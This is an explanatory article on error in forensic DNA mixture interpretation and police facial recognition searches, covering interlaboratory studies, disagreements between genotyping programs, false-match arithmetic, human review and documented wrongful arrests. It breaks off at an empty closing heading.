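In the 2013 MIX13 study, 108 laboratories in the United States and Canada interpreted DNA data from five invented cases. The hardest involved a ski mask found near a bank robbery. NIST had mixed equal amounts of DNA from four people, chosen so that no location showed more than four alleles, so the mixture looked as if it came from only two. Laboratories compared it with three suspects. Two had contributed to the mixture, and the third was an innocent person whose profile NIST had constructed from alleles that the four real people carried.

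Seventy-four laboratories, or 69%, wrongly included the suspect. Another 27 called the comparison inconclusive, and seven excluded him. Most of those that included him used a statistic called the combined probability of inclusion, which estimates the share of the population whose alleles all appear somewhere in the mixture. Their figures ran from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000. The statistic does not account for peak heights, or for whether the alleles can be divided among four people if the suspect is one of them. One test kit showed that he had an allele missing from the mixture, but six of the 18 laboratories that used that kit still included him.

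Analysts in the same laboratory disagreed too. At one laboratory, five of ten found the comparison inconclusive, three excluded the innocent suspect and two included him. At another, all 25 called it inconclusive, which suggests that training and clear rules can make analysts more consistent.

Butler, Kline and Coble warn that the results "cannot support any broad claims" of poor performance in past casework. Some laboratories had skipped the second analyst's review that a real report would get, and the ski mask was an unusually difficult test. Two other cases each included a suspect who had not contributed DNA, and in each case only one laboratory wrongly included that suspect. NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) also cautions that the results may not reflect error rates in real cases. So 69% is not the rate at which laboratories incriminate innocent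 people. But the reply does not justify using the statistic, which most of the laboratories had applied to a mixture it could not handle.

Courts have also convicted people on false inclusions. *Forensic DNA Errors* (Hampikian, 2018) describes a man convicted of taking part in a sexual assault by several attackers because a mixture of male DNA, tested at 17 locations on the Y chromosome, appeared to include him. The match was a coincidence, and Taiwanese and American researchers helped overturn his conviction.

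### From a mixture to a likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping software replaces the choice of one explanation with a calculation over all of them. The most widely used programs in the United States are STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the Pennsylvania company Cybergenetics. The details differ, but the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. An analyst removes false signals from the data and, for most programs, sets the number of people who contributed.
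2. The program considers the combinations of genotypes that this number of people could have.
3. It gives each combination a weight according to how well it explains the peaks, allowing for stutter, drop-out, damaged DNA and different amounts from each person. STRmix does this by trying a very large number of random combinations and spending more time on those that fit well.
4. It calculates a likelihood ratio for the suspect at each location.
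5. It multiplies the ratios from all the locations.

Return to the peaks at 15, 16 and 17, and suppose that the victim is 15,16 and supplied most of the DNA. Only the second person is unknown. With invented numbers, the program might give 16,17 a weight of 0.80, 15,17 a weight of 0.15 and 17,17 a weight of 0.05. In the population, 10% of people are 16,17, another 10% are 15,17, and 4% are 17,17. If the suspect is 16,17, the fourth step is:

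- if he contributed: 0.80
- if an unknown person did: (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.15 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.04) = 0.097
- likelihood ratio: 0.80 ÷ 0.097, or about 8

If the peaks had left no doubt that the second person was 16,17, the ratio would have been 1 divided by 0.10, or 10, so the uncertainty slightly weakens the evidence. A suspect who was 15,17 would get a ratio of only about 1.5, and one who was 17,17 would get about 0.5, which is weak evidence in his favour. The older inclusion statistic would have been the same for all three suspects.

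Ratios of 8 at each of twenty locations would multiply to more than a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). If a different model gave 4 at each location, the result would be about a trillion, a million times smaller. Modest disagreements about individual peaks can therefore produce enormous differences in the number a jury hears.

The software would have avoided the main error in MIX13. The one laboratory that used TrueAllele on the ski mask found evidence against the innocent suspect being a contributor, and STRmix later gave a similar result. But people still make decisions that affect the answer. These include how many contributors to assume, which population's allele frequencies to use, and whether to assume that a known person, such as the victim, is in the mixture. The laboratory also fits some of the model's settings to its own equipment.

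The laboratory also chooses a threshold height and ignores any peaks below it. A high threshold removes real DNA from people who left very little, but lowering it lets in more noise, which the program may treat as somebody's alleles.

### The Hillary case

Prosecutors charged Oral "Nick" Hillary with the October 2011 killing of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Hillary had been involved with the boy's mother. Scrapings from under Garrett's fingernails may have held a trace of a second person's DNA. According to Law & Crime, an earlier analysis had found too little genetic information, and Cybergenetics found no match. The prosecution then sent the data to STRmix's developers in New Zealand.

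Their result was a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary's having contributed, according to Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, a letter co-written by the STRmix developer John Buckleton. The letter also quotes a 2014 email from Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele. In Perlin's runs, the evidence for and against Hillary cancelled out at best, and most runs counted against his having contributed. The two programs therefore disagreed about whether the DNA incriminated him at all.

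In August 2016 Judge Felix Catena excluded the STRmix result because of a "lack of internal validation by the New York State Police crime lab". STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* quotes his ruling. The lab had tested the sample but had never checked how STRmix performed on data from its own equipment. Catena acquitted Hillary the following month.

Neither decision established which program was right. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) claims that using all the data "showed he wasn't there". Perlin had been more cautious in his email, writing that Hillary could have contributed 1% to 5% of the DNA but that there was no statistical support for this. Kalafut and colleagues think TrueAllele's much lower threshold plausibly explains any difference between the programs.

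### 24 or 1.2 million?

A later federal case in California allows a closer comparison. The defendant, accused of possessing drugs, wanted the jury to hear a software result indicating that the DNA on a plastic bag was probably not his, and the prosecution tried to keep it out. William Thompson, the critic of forensic laboratories, advised the prosecutors and then wrote up the case.

When the same DNA mixture was analysed with STRmix and TrueAllele, both results made the evidence more probable if a particular man had not contributed than if he had. It was 24 times more probable in STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable in TrueAllele, depending on the population used for comparison. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, traced the gap to differences in thresholds, modelling, and estimates of how much DNA each person had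 left. He concluded that such analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

The developers of both programs replied that they had agreed on the main point, since both results favoured exclusion. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in *Commentary on*, a case report by Thompson, blamed the data that each program had received. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks. STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units, had used 24. Both groups of developers then reran STRmix with other settings:

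| Run | Threshold (units) | Contributors assumed | How many times more probable if he did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele, original | no fixed threshold | 2 | 1.2 to 16.7 million |
| STRmix, original | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
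| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| STRmix, Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The two groups did not use identical settings, and Kalafut and colleagues note that their analysis was not casework quality. Still, the reruns support the explanation that the input caused much of the gap. At a threshold of 10 units, STRmix's result was within a factor of about four of TrueAllele's lowest figure. The reruns also support Thompson's broader point, since one program gave results from about 3 to 30 million for the same sample. Perlin and colleagues say that more data yielded more information, but their strongest result came at a threshold of 20 units, even though STRmix had more peaks to use at 10.

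Thompson wants analysts to repeat uncertain analyses with different thresholds and numbers of contributors, and to report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues object that this would leave the analyst with a dozen numbers and no way to know which to recommend, and would tempt lawyers to pick whichever best suited their case. They point out that laboratories set the threshold in advance, and they saw no sign of a third person on the bag. They compare the programs to two weather forecasters whose disagreement alone does not show which is better, though their past records might.

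Rerunning the software with different settings can't identify the correct answer, but a fact-finder who hears only "24" or only "1.2 million" can't tell how much the figure depends on a setting. A fixed threshold prevents an analyst from adjusting it to suit one side. The laboratory can still report the other results without losing this protection if it decides in advance which result is the main one.

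The figure of 24 was one end of a range. Programs often report the lower end, which is cautious when the DNA points towards a suspect but, Thompson notes, makes the case for exclusion look stronger when it points away from him. The version of STRmix that laboratories used did not show the upper end. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023, so no jury heard any of this.

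### What validation can settle

In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, NIST's review of mixture methods, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) conclude that a sample has "no single, true likelihood ratio", because the number depends on the model and on people's assumptions. They still call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for judging who contributed to a mixture. They had set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, but after public comments on the 2021 draft they decided that they could not reach an overall conclusion, partly because there is no true ratio to compare a program's answer with.

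Validation can still reveal a bad program. Testers can compare a prepared sample with thousands of people who did not contribute to it. If the program's ratios are accurate, no more than one in a thousand of those people will get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If twenty in a thousand do, the ratios are too high. But this checks the ratios only as a group, so good results on easy samples could hide poor results on difficult ones. Butler and colleagues therefore say that anyone judging a result needs validation data from samples as complex as the one in the case.

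Outsiders often can't get such data. The review found that public validation records lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment, and that analysts' regular proficiency tests mostly used DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Several laboratories invited NIST to inspect their records privately. NIST declined, reasoning that the public would then just have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

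More recent work suggests that the programs give consistent results. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found that it performed consistently across different kits and equipment. It also reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code is public, generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele and has a commercial interest in the result, reported in a 2025 study that different laboratories and analysts using the program get the same answer from the same data. But users can all get the same wrong answer. In the California case, the programs had also received different data, and much of the dispute was about which peaks to give them.

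## Why can a facial recognition search put the wrong person first?

DNA mixture software usually evaluates a suspect police have already named, whereas a facial recognition search supplies the name. The search can supply a name even if the person police are looking for isn't in the photo database.

### From a face to a ranked list

A typical search has four steps:

1. The software finds the face in the uploaded picture, called the probe image, and lines it up in a standard position.
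2. A neural network turns the face into a long list of numbers, called a template. Its developers have trained it so that two photos of the same person give similar templates and photos of different people give dissimilar ones.
3. The software compares this template with the stored template of every face in the gallery. Each comparison gives a similarity score.
4. It sorts the scores and returns the people with the highest ones as the candidate list.

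Police can set up the last step in two ways, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Traditionally, they have had the software return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low the scores. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all eight are the wrong people, and one of them is still first. Police can instead set a threshold, a minimum score below which the software returns nobody.

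A threshold protects innocent people only if police keep to it. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, gives an example in his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*. With the threshold at 45, a search returns nothing. The operator may then lower it to 42, and two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

### What a "93 percent match" means

A facial recognition score measures how closely two photos resemble each other on a scale that the developer chose, so a score of 93 out of 100 does not mean there is a 93% chance that they show the same person. Some developers use a scale of 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score can change between versions of the same product.

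Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision gave them a similarity score of 0.41, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave them 0.56, which was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high.

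Knowing how often photos of two different people reach a score is much more useful than knowing the score alone, but it still doesn't give the probability that the candidate is the culprit. Suppose that one in a million pairs of different people would score 93 or more. In a gallery of five million, about five people other than the culprit will reach 93, so the search could show that score whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. If he is in it and also reaches 93, he is one of about six people who do. If he isn't in it, none of them is the culprit.

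Some police officers nevertheless treat the output as conclusive. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites a media investigation in which an officer called an unverified result a "100% match".

### How a large gallery produces false matches

The arithmetic behind those five people is simple. If the culprit is absent and the software compares his face with every face in the gallery:

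expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

Here a comparison counts as a match if its score reaches the threshold, so raising the threshold lowers the false match rate. The table shows how many false matches to expect from one search at three thresholds, which give false match rates of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 100 million.

| People in the gallery | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
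|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 12 million | 120 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 50 million | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |

If searches average one false match each, a single search may still return none or several. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the gallery size. For a gallery of a million people and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance is 63%.

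Suppose that police run 100 searches with these settings, that the culprit is in the gallery in half of them, and that the software puts him first in 48 of those 50. In the other 50, it will return at least one person about 32 times, always the wrong one. Leaving aside the two searches that missed him, the top candidate is wrong in 32 cases out of 80, or 40%, although the software is wrong in only one comparison in a million. Without a threshold, all 50 searches for an absent culprit would put an innocent person first.

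A threshold high enough to give one false match in 100 million comparisons would almost eliminate these errors, but it would also remove some correct matches, particularly when the picture is poor and the culprit's own photo gets a low score. Detectives with a blurred still and no other leads therefore have a reason to lower the threshold.

The formula works for algorithms that compare the probe with each face separately. Most do, but a significant minority do not. Some of these adjust their scores so that the rate of false alarms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST says that the error rate of such algorithms can be found only by testing actual gallery searches.

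The wrong people on the list are there because they resemble the person in the picture, and a bigger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this with police booking photos of Black men. They removed each of eight men from the gallery, searched for him, and recorded how similar the top candidate was to him, on a scale where identical templates score 1. The average was 0.18 with 500 photos in the gallery, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with about 24,000. Eight men is a small sample, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, so its size may not explain the whole increase. But other studies they review found the same pattern in much larger samples.

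A witness is less likely to catch a false match from facial recognition than one from DNA. The software picks a man because his face resembles the attacker's, so a witness who sees his photo in a lineup may mistake him for the attacker too. Someone who matches a DNA profile by coincidence probably won't look like the attacker, which gives a witness a fair chance of ruling him out.

### What NIST's accuracy figures cover

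The best algorithms are extremely accurate on good photos. In NIST's February 2023 results, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports, the French company Idemia's algorithm was correct 99.88% of the time in a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the Idemia business that sells to governments, announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot categories and that its errors in matching border photos to visa photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

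A figure like 99.88% is the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the software found them. It doesn't measure how often the software returns somebody when the right person is absent, which NIST measures separately. If police use a fixed-length list, an algorithm with that score could still return a wrong person in every search for someone who isn't in the gallery.

Photo quality matters just as much. Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in NIST's tests, says in *FRVT 1:N Identification* that the main gallery tests search mugshots, webcam pictures, profile views, visa photos, and pictures from border posts and kiosks. NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that the low error rates came from "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) did include some worse pictures, about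 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video, alongside 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits.

Recent algorithms can also match faces in photos that are far from a passport pose. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for himself with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, from pictures that included a full profile, a face in shadow and a head tilted by 55 degrees. They still failed on a few pictures. One search left him outside the top 50, and with another picture only one algorithm found him, ranking him fifteenth. The test involved only one man, but it makes it hard to argue that any awkward angle will cause the software to fail.

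Grother says face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. A detective can check which algorithm the department uses and see whether an image is blurred, but usually can't tell whether the culprit is in the database, because the culprit hasn't been identified yet.

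### Differences by sex, age and race

NIST has found that facial recognition algorithms confuse people within some demographic groups much more often than within others. False matches are generally more common among women than men, and among people born in Africa and Asia than those born in Eastern Europe. They are also generally more common among the old and the very young than among people of other ages. NIST mostly uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it lacks detailed ethnicity data.

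With the same threshold for everyone, one algorithm gave a false match in about one in 72 comparisons between different Nigerian women over 65, and in about one in 16,000 between different Polish men aged 20 to 35. The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's gallery tests, one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often in searches for East Asian women as in searches for East European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to make a false match.

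NIST gives an example of how a group that makes up a small part of a gallery can still get most of the false matches. The gallery holds 80,000 men and 20,000 women. The false match rate is one in 10 million between men and one in 100,000 between women, and the software never confuses a man with a woman. A search for a man who isn't in the gallery then has a 0.8% chance of returning a false match. For a woman who isn't in the gallery, the chance is about 18%.

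According to *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* (Swarns, 2023), NIST found in 2019 that Black and Asian people were 10 to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white people. Swarns is the executive director of the Innocence Project. This range can't apply to every product, and NIST says some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. NIST advises buyers to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches.

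According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur mainly because different people have similar faces, even in pristine photos, and the rates can differ between groups when the developer's training photos included too few people from some of them. Bad photography does not explain these gaps, but it does cause misses, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

If a search always returns a fixed number of candidates and the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, whatever demographic group the culprit belongs to. But the wrong candidates probably get higher match scores in some groups than in others.

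### Blurred and angled stills

None of the 18.27 million images in NIST's 2019 study of these differences came from video surveillance. To test how poor image quality affects searches, Cuellar and her colleagues generated synthetic faces and gradually degraded them, changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, angle and resolution one at a time. In each of 256 runs, they searched for 167 altered faces in a gallery of 167 unaltered ones. About half of the altered faces had no counterpart in the gallery.

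Facial recognition missed more true matches as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches mostly became less common, because a badly blurred face no longer scored highly against anyone, but low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. Both kinds of error were more common for women and for Black faces, and most common for Black women.

More worryingly, Grother reports that different people got high similarity scores when he shrank faces to 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches also became more frequent as heads turned away from the camera. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, since the two come from different algorithms and different kinds of image damage. NIST says poor image quality may increase or reduce the differences in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully worked out when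 it does each.

The fall in false matches gives little protection when a police search always returns a fixed number of candidates. Blur lowers the score of the culprit's photo, so other people fill the list, and a stranger can rank above the culprit even when the culprit is in the gallery.

Cuellar and her colleagues conclude that even in the worst conditions the software was substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They list an example false positive rate of 0.0001% for facial recognition on good images, against 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. But their own gallery had only 167 faces. If the facial recognition figure is a rate per comparison, it is one in a million, which would produce about 12 false matches in a gallery of 12 million, as the table above shows.

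There is little direct evidence on how often real police searches go wrong. Swarns reports that James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, acknowledged that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people "96% of the time". This was his estimate, not the result of a controlled test. It is compatible with the 99.88% figure for mugshots, since Detroit's searches used different pictures and many of the people in them may not have been in the city's database.

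### Can a human reviewer catch the mistake?

People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and facial recognition software gives them the hardest ones to compare. This weakens police departments' usual answer that the software only suggests candidates and a person decides.

Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional examiners compared a photo with the eight most similar pictures from a gallery of more than a million passport photos and made the correct identification only about 70% of the time. In a later experiment, newer algorithms made the examiner's job harder because the wrong candidates looked more like the target. In a third experiment, Australian government examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces, and longer lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones. The list in one Michigan case that ended in a wrongful arrest had 243 faces.

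Training doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will match faces accurately. A study described by the Australian university UNSW (2018) tested several groups of people on pairs of faces. Accuracy varied widely within every group, and individual scores across the whole study ranged from about 50%, which is close to guessing, to 100%. According to Grother's summary, forensic examiners, other trained reviewers and "super-recognisers" (people with an unusual natural talent for faces) did about equally well on average. A department that relies on one reviewer would therefore need to test that person to know whether their accuracy is excellent or close to guessing.

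The same study found that combining one examiner's answer with the best algorithm's gave the most accurate results, but that is different from showing the examiner the algorithm's answer first.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing an earlier answer affects people's judgments of faces. They showed 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person, and asked how certain they were that each pair matched. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the labels came from a computer or from a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the pair. They excluded 33 volunteers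 who failed an easy check with celebrities' faces.

| What the volunteers saw | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 73% to 75%. Labels attributed to a computer had the same effect as labels attributed to a human, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's.

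The increase from 17% to 25% is moderate, and the participants were untrained volunteers judging labels that the researchers had assigned, not real mistakes by an algorithm. Trained examiners with more time may resist the effect better. But the problem could also be worse in a real search, because the algorithm has already ranked every candidate above thousands or millions of other people, and a detective may know things about a candidate that make him seem guilty.

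Later experiments also found that people are bad at correcting the software. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people the answers of a simulated recognition system. This made them more accurate, but they consistently did worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors, even when it was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people normally get right. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that a recognition system helped people when mismatched faces were rare, as they are at a border or a bank, but that its advice could also bias them.

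Human review is still better than none. In the 100 searches described earlier, the software put the culprit first 48 times and an innocent person first 32 times. If the reviewers performed like Howard's volunteers with the "same person" label, they would approve about 35 of the 48 correct candidates and 8 of the 32 wrong ones. The share of innocent people among the names that reach a detective would fall from 40% to about 19%, but the reviewers would also reject about 13 correct leads.

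Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people catch the software's mistakes as easily as other mismatches. Howard and colleagues point out that similar facial features may mislead both people and software, so some of the software's errors will be particularly hard for a person to see. Departments can at least give reviewers shorter lists. According to ID Tech Wire, NIST was publishing figures by 2024 on how even a low threshold can shorten them.

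Grother thinks that people may be better than software at ruling a candidate out, by finding a small feature such as a mole that appears in only one of the pictures. A reviewer can do this only if the still is sharp enough to show the mole. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared low-resolution faces with good reference photos. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had clearly established how low the resolution can go before human judgement becomes unreliable.

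## Has facial recognition led to wrongful convictions, or only wrongful arrests?

The documented errors are wrongful arrests. As of December 2026, there appears to be no reported case of an American court overturning a conviction because facial recognition pointed police to the wrong person. This is fairly weak evidence that no such conviction exists, because such a case could easily be recorded under another cause. The National Registry of Exonerations sorts cases by causes such as mistaken witness identification. If a face search gave police a name and a witness then wrongly picked that person from a set of photos, the registry could list the witness's mistake without anyone knowing about the search.

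A wrongful arrest can keep a person behind bars for as long as a wrongful conviction. Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail in the St. Louis area on charges that prosecutors later dropped, slightly longer than Farah Jama spent in prison in Australia after a jury convicted him on contaminated DNA evidence.

### How many arrests?

The most widely used count comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested and campaigns against police use of the technology. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 because of an incorrect facial recognition result. The list covers only publicly known cases, which tend to come to light when someone sues or a journalist investigates.

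By June the number was 15, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Even that is probably too low. At least three other reported cases are missing from the April list:

- Kylese Perryman, who sued police in Minnesota with the help of the ACLU of Minnesota
- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose suit against a Kentucky detective led to a federal ruling in November 2026
- a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, Florida, whom Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls "Nick"

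Adding them to the 14 gives at least 17 (the fifteenth person in the June count may be one of the three).

The total also depends on what counts as a facial recognition error. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 included Jason Vernau, whom Miami police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. The software had correctly identified him in the bank's footage, but he had been there on legitimate business. He was wrongfully arrested without a false match, which may be why he isn't on the ACLU's list.

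The public count of wrongful arrests was at least eight people in January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Florence Kentucky Police Department* page. It has roughly doubled since then, but this doesn't show that errors are becoming more common, because some of the additions are old cases. For example, military police detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case was added almost five years later.

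### Five cases

Robert Williams's case began with the theft of five watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's camera through facial recognition, which produced the list of 243 candidates mentioned earlier. An old driving licence photo of Williams was ninth, and an examiner chose it as the lead. Detroit police then put it in a lineup of six photos, and a security contractor picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

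In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show that it was someone else. Police detained him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors soon dropped the case. Nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft. He later found a video he had made at that time while driving home from work.

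Facial recognition also misidentified Nijeer Parks, although the picture in his case was better. In January 2019 a man accused of stealing snacks from a hotel shop in Woodbridge, New Jersey, handed officers a fake driving licence and escaped in a hire car, nearly hitting one of them. A facial recognition search using the licence photo returned Parks. A detective compared the photo with the one on Parks's real identity card and concluded that they showed the same man.

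Parks was about 30 miles away at the time of the theft. He went to the police station to clear up the mistake and spent ten days in jail. The real thief had left physical evidence behind, but as Yu and Wessler note, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Prosecutors dropped the charges in November 2019. Before that, Parks had seriously considered pleading guilty. He had earlier drug convictions, and he told The New York Times he feared getting ten years if he lost at trial.

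Gatlin's case started with a much worse image. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Months later, a transit detective uploaded a blurry still of one attacker, who was wearing a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several people from local booking photos, and the detective settled on Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the place and no history of violence.

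The detective then showed photos to the injured guard. According to The Washington Post, the guard first chose someone else, and a body camera recorded the detective steering him until he picked Gatlin. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021. A judge eventually threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2024. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, according to a post about his lawsuit, *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

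In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Kimberlee Williams, whose case is unrelated to Robert Williams's, was living in Oklahoma at the time. A bank investigator sent a picture from the security footage to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Kimberlee Williams's name and photo.

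The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition had identified Williams, without explaining who had run the search or how. To police in the other two counties, the investigator wrote only that someone had "recognized" the woman in the footage as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Yu and Wessler write that, besides the facial recognition lead, the detectives relied only on their own comparison of the photos, in which they thought the two women looked alike. One fraudulent cheque was made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, but nobody investigated that name or checked whether Williams had been in Maryland. She had never been there, and her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

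Williams was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base when a routine identity check turned up the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two of the Maryland counties. After prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in mid-December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from her home.

Something similar happened to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A woman with a fake military ID had taken money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and a facial recognition search on the security footage led to Lipps. A detective looked at her licence photo and social media pictures and decided that her face, build and hair matched. US Marshals arrested her with their guns drawn in July 2025 while she was looking after her neighbours' children, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

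Accounts of how long Lipps was in jail range from four months in that post to six in McConvey (2026), *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Local reporting in Fargo explains much of the difference. She waited 108 days in Tennessee before officers from North Dakota collected her, and she got out on Christmas Eve, a little over five months after her arrest. Her lawyer had obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the crimes.

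Lipps and Kimberlee Williams were in jail so long partly because of how extradition works. When one state asks another to hand over a suspect, the court in the second state checks whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, but doesn't decide whether she committed the crime. The warrants did name both women, so an alibi was of little use until they reached the state that had accused them.

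### How a lookalike becomes an eyewitness identification

In most lineups built around a facial recognition match, the witness and the software are responding to the same resemblance, so the witness's choice is not separate evidence that the software was right. The contractor's choice of Robert Williams and the guard's choice of Gatlin both looked like separate evidence.

In a photo lineup, police put the suspect's photo among photos of fillers, who are people known to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will usually choose a filler, and police will know that the witness was wrong. But a suspect found by a face search was chosen because he resembles the culprit, while the fillers may only fit the same general description. Even an honest witness with a fairly good memory may then pick an innocent suspect.

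Suppose, with invented figures, that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup and pick an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time. An identification is then useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 6, or 10. If the innocent suspect is instead a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, the ratio is only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

In the previous section's example of 100 searches, the software put the culprit first 48 times and an innocent person first 32 times. If police showed every top candidate to a witness, at these rates the witnesses would pick about 29 of the culprits and 13 of the innocent people. About 31% of the people they identified would be innocent, compared with 40% before the lineup. With ordinary innocent suspects, the share would have fallen to about 6%. An officer who thinks of the lineup as an independent check will therefore be far too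 confident in the result.

According to Yu and Wessler, contaminated lineups led to at least seven of the wrongful arrests on their list. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only check was an officer's comparison of the photos. That comparison has the same weakness as a contaminated lineup, and the officer usually knows which match the software returned.

Better fillers would help, and so would having the lineup run by someone who doesn't know which photo is the suspect's. But neither removes the resemblance that put the suspect there, so police also need evidence unrelated to his face, such as phone location data, fingerprints or a bank record. Police often already had such evidence. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A face search had led police to him, and a photo lineup followed.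 But Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of number plate records had found no record of his car near the restaurant, according to the ACLU of Florida.

The physical differences could also be obvious. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the man in the picture. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

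### Why a wrongful conviction could stay hidden

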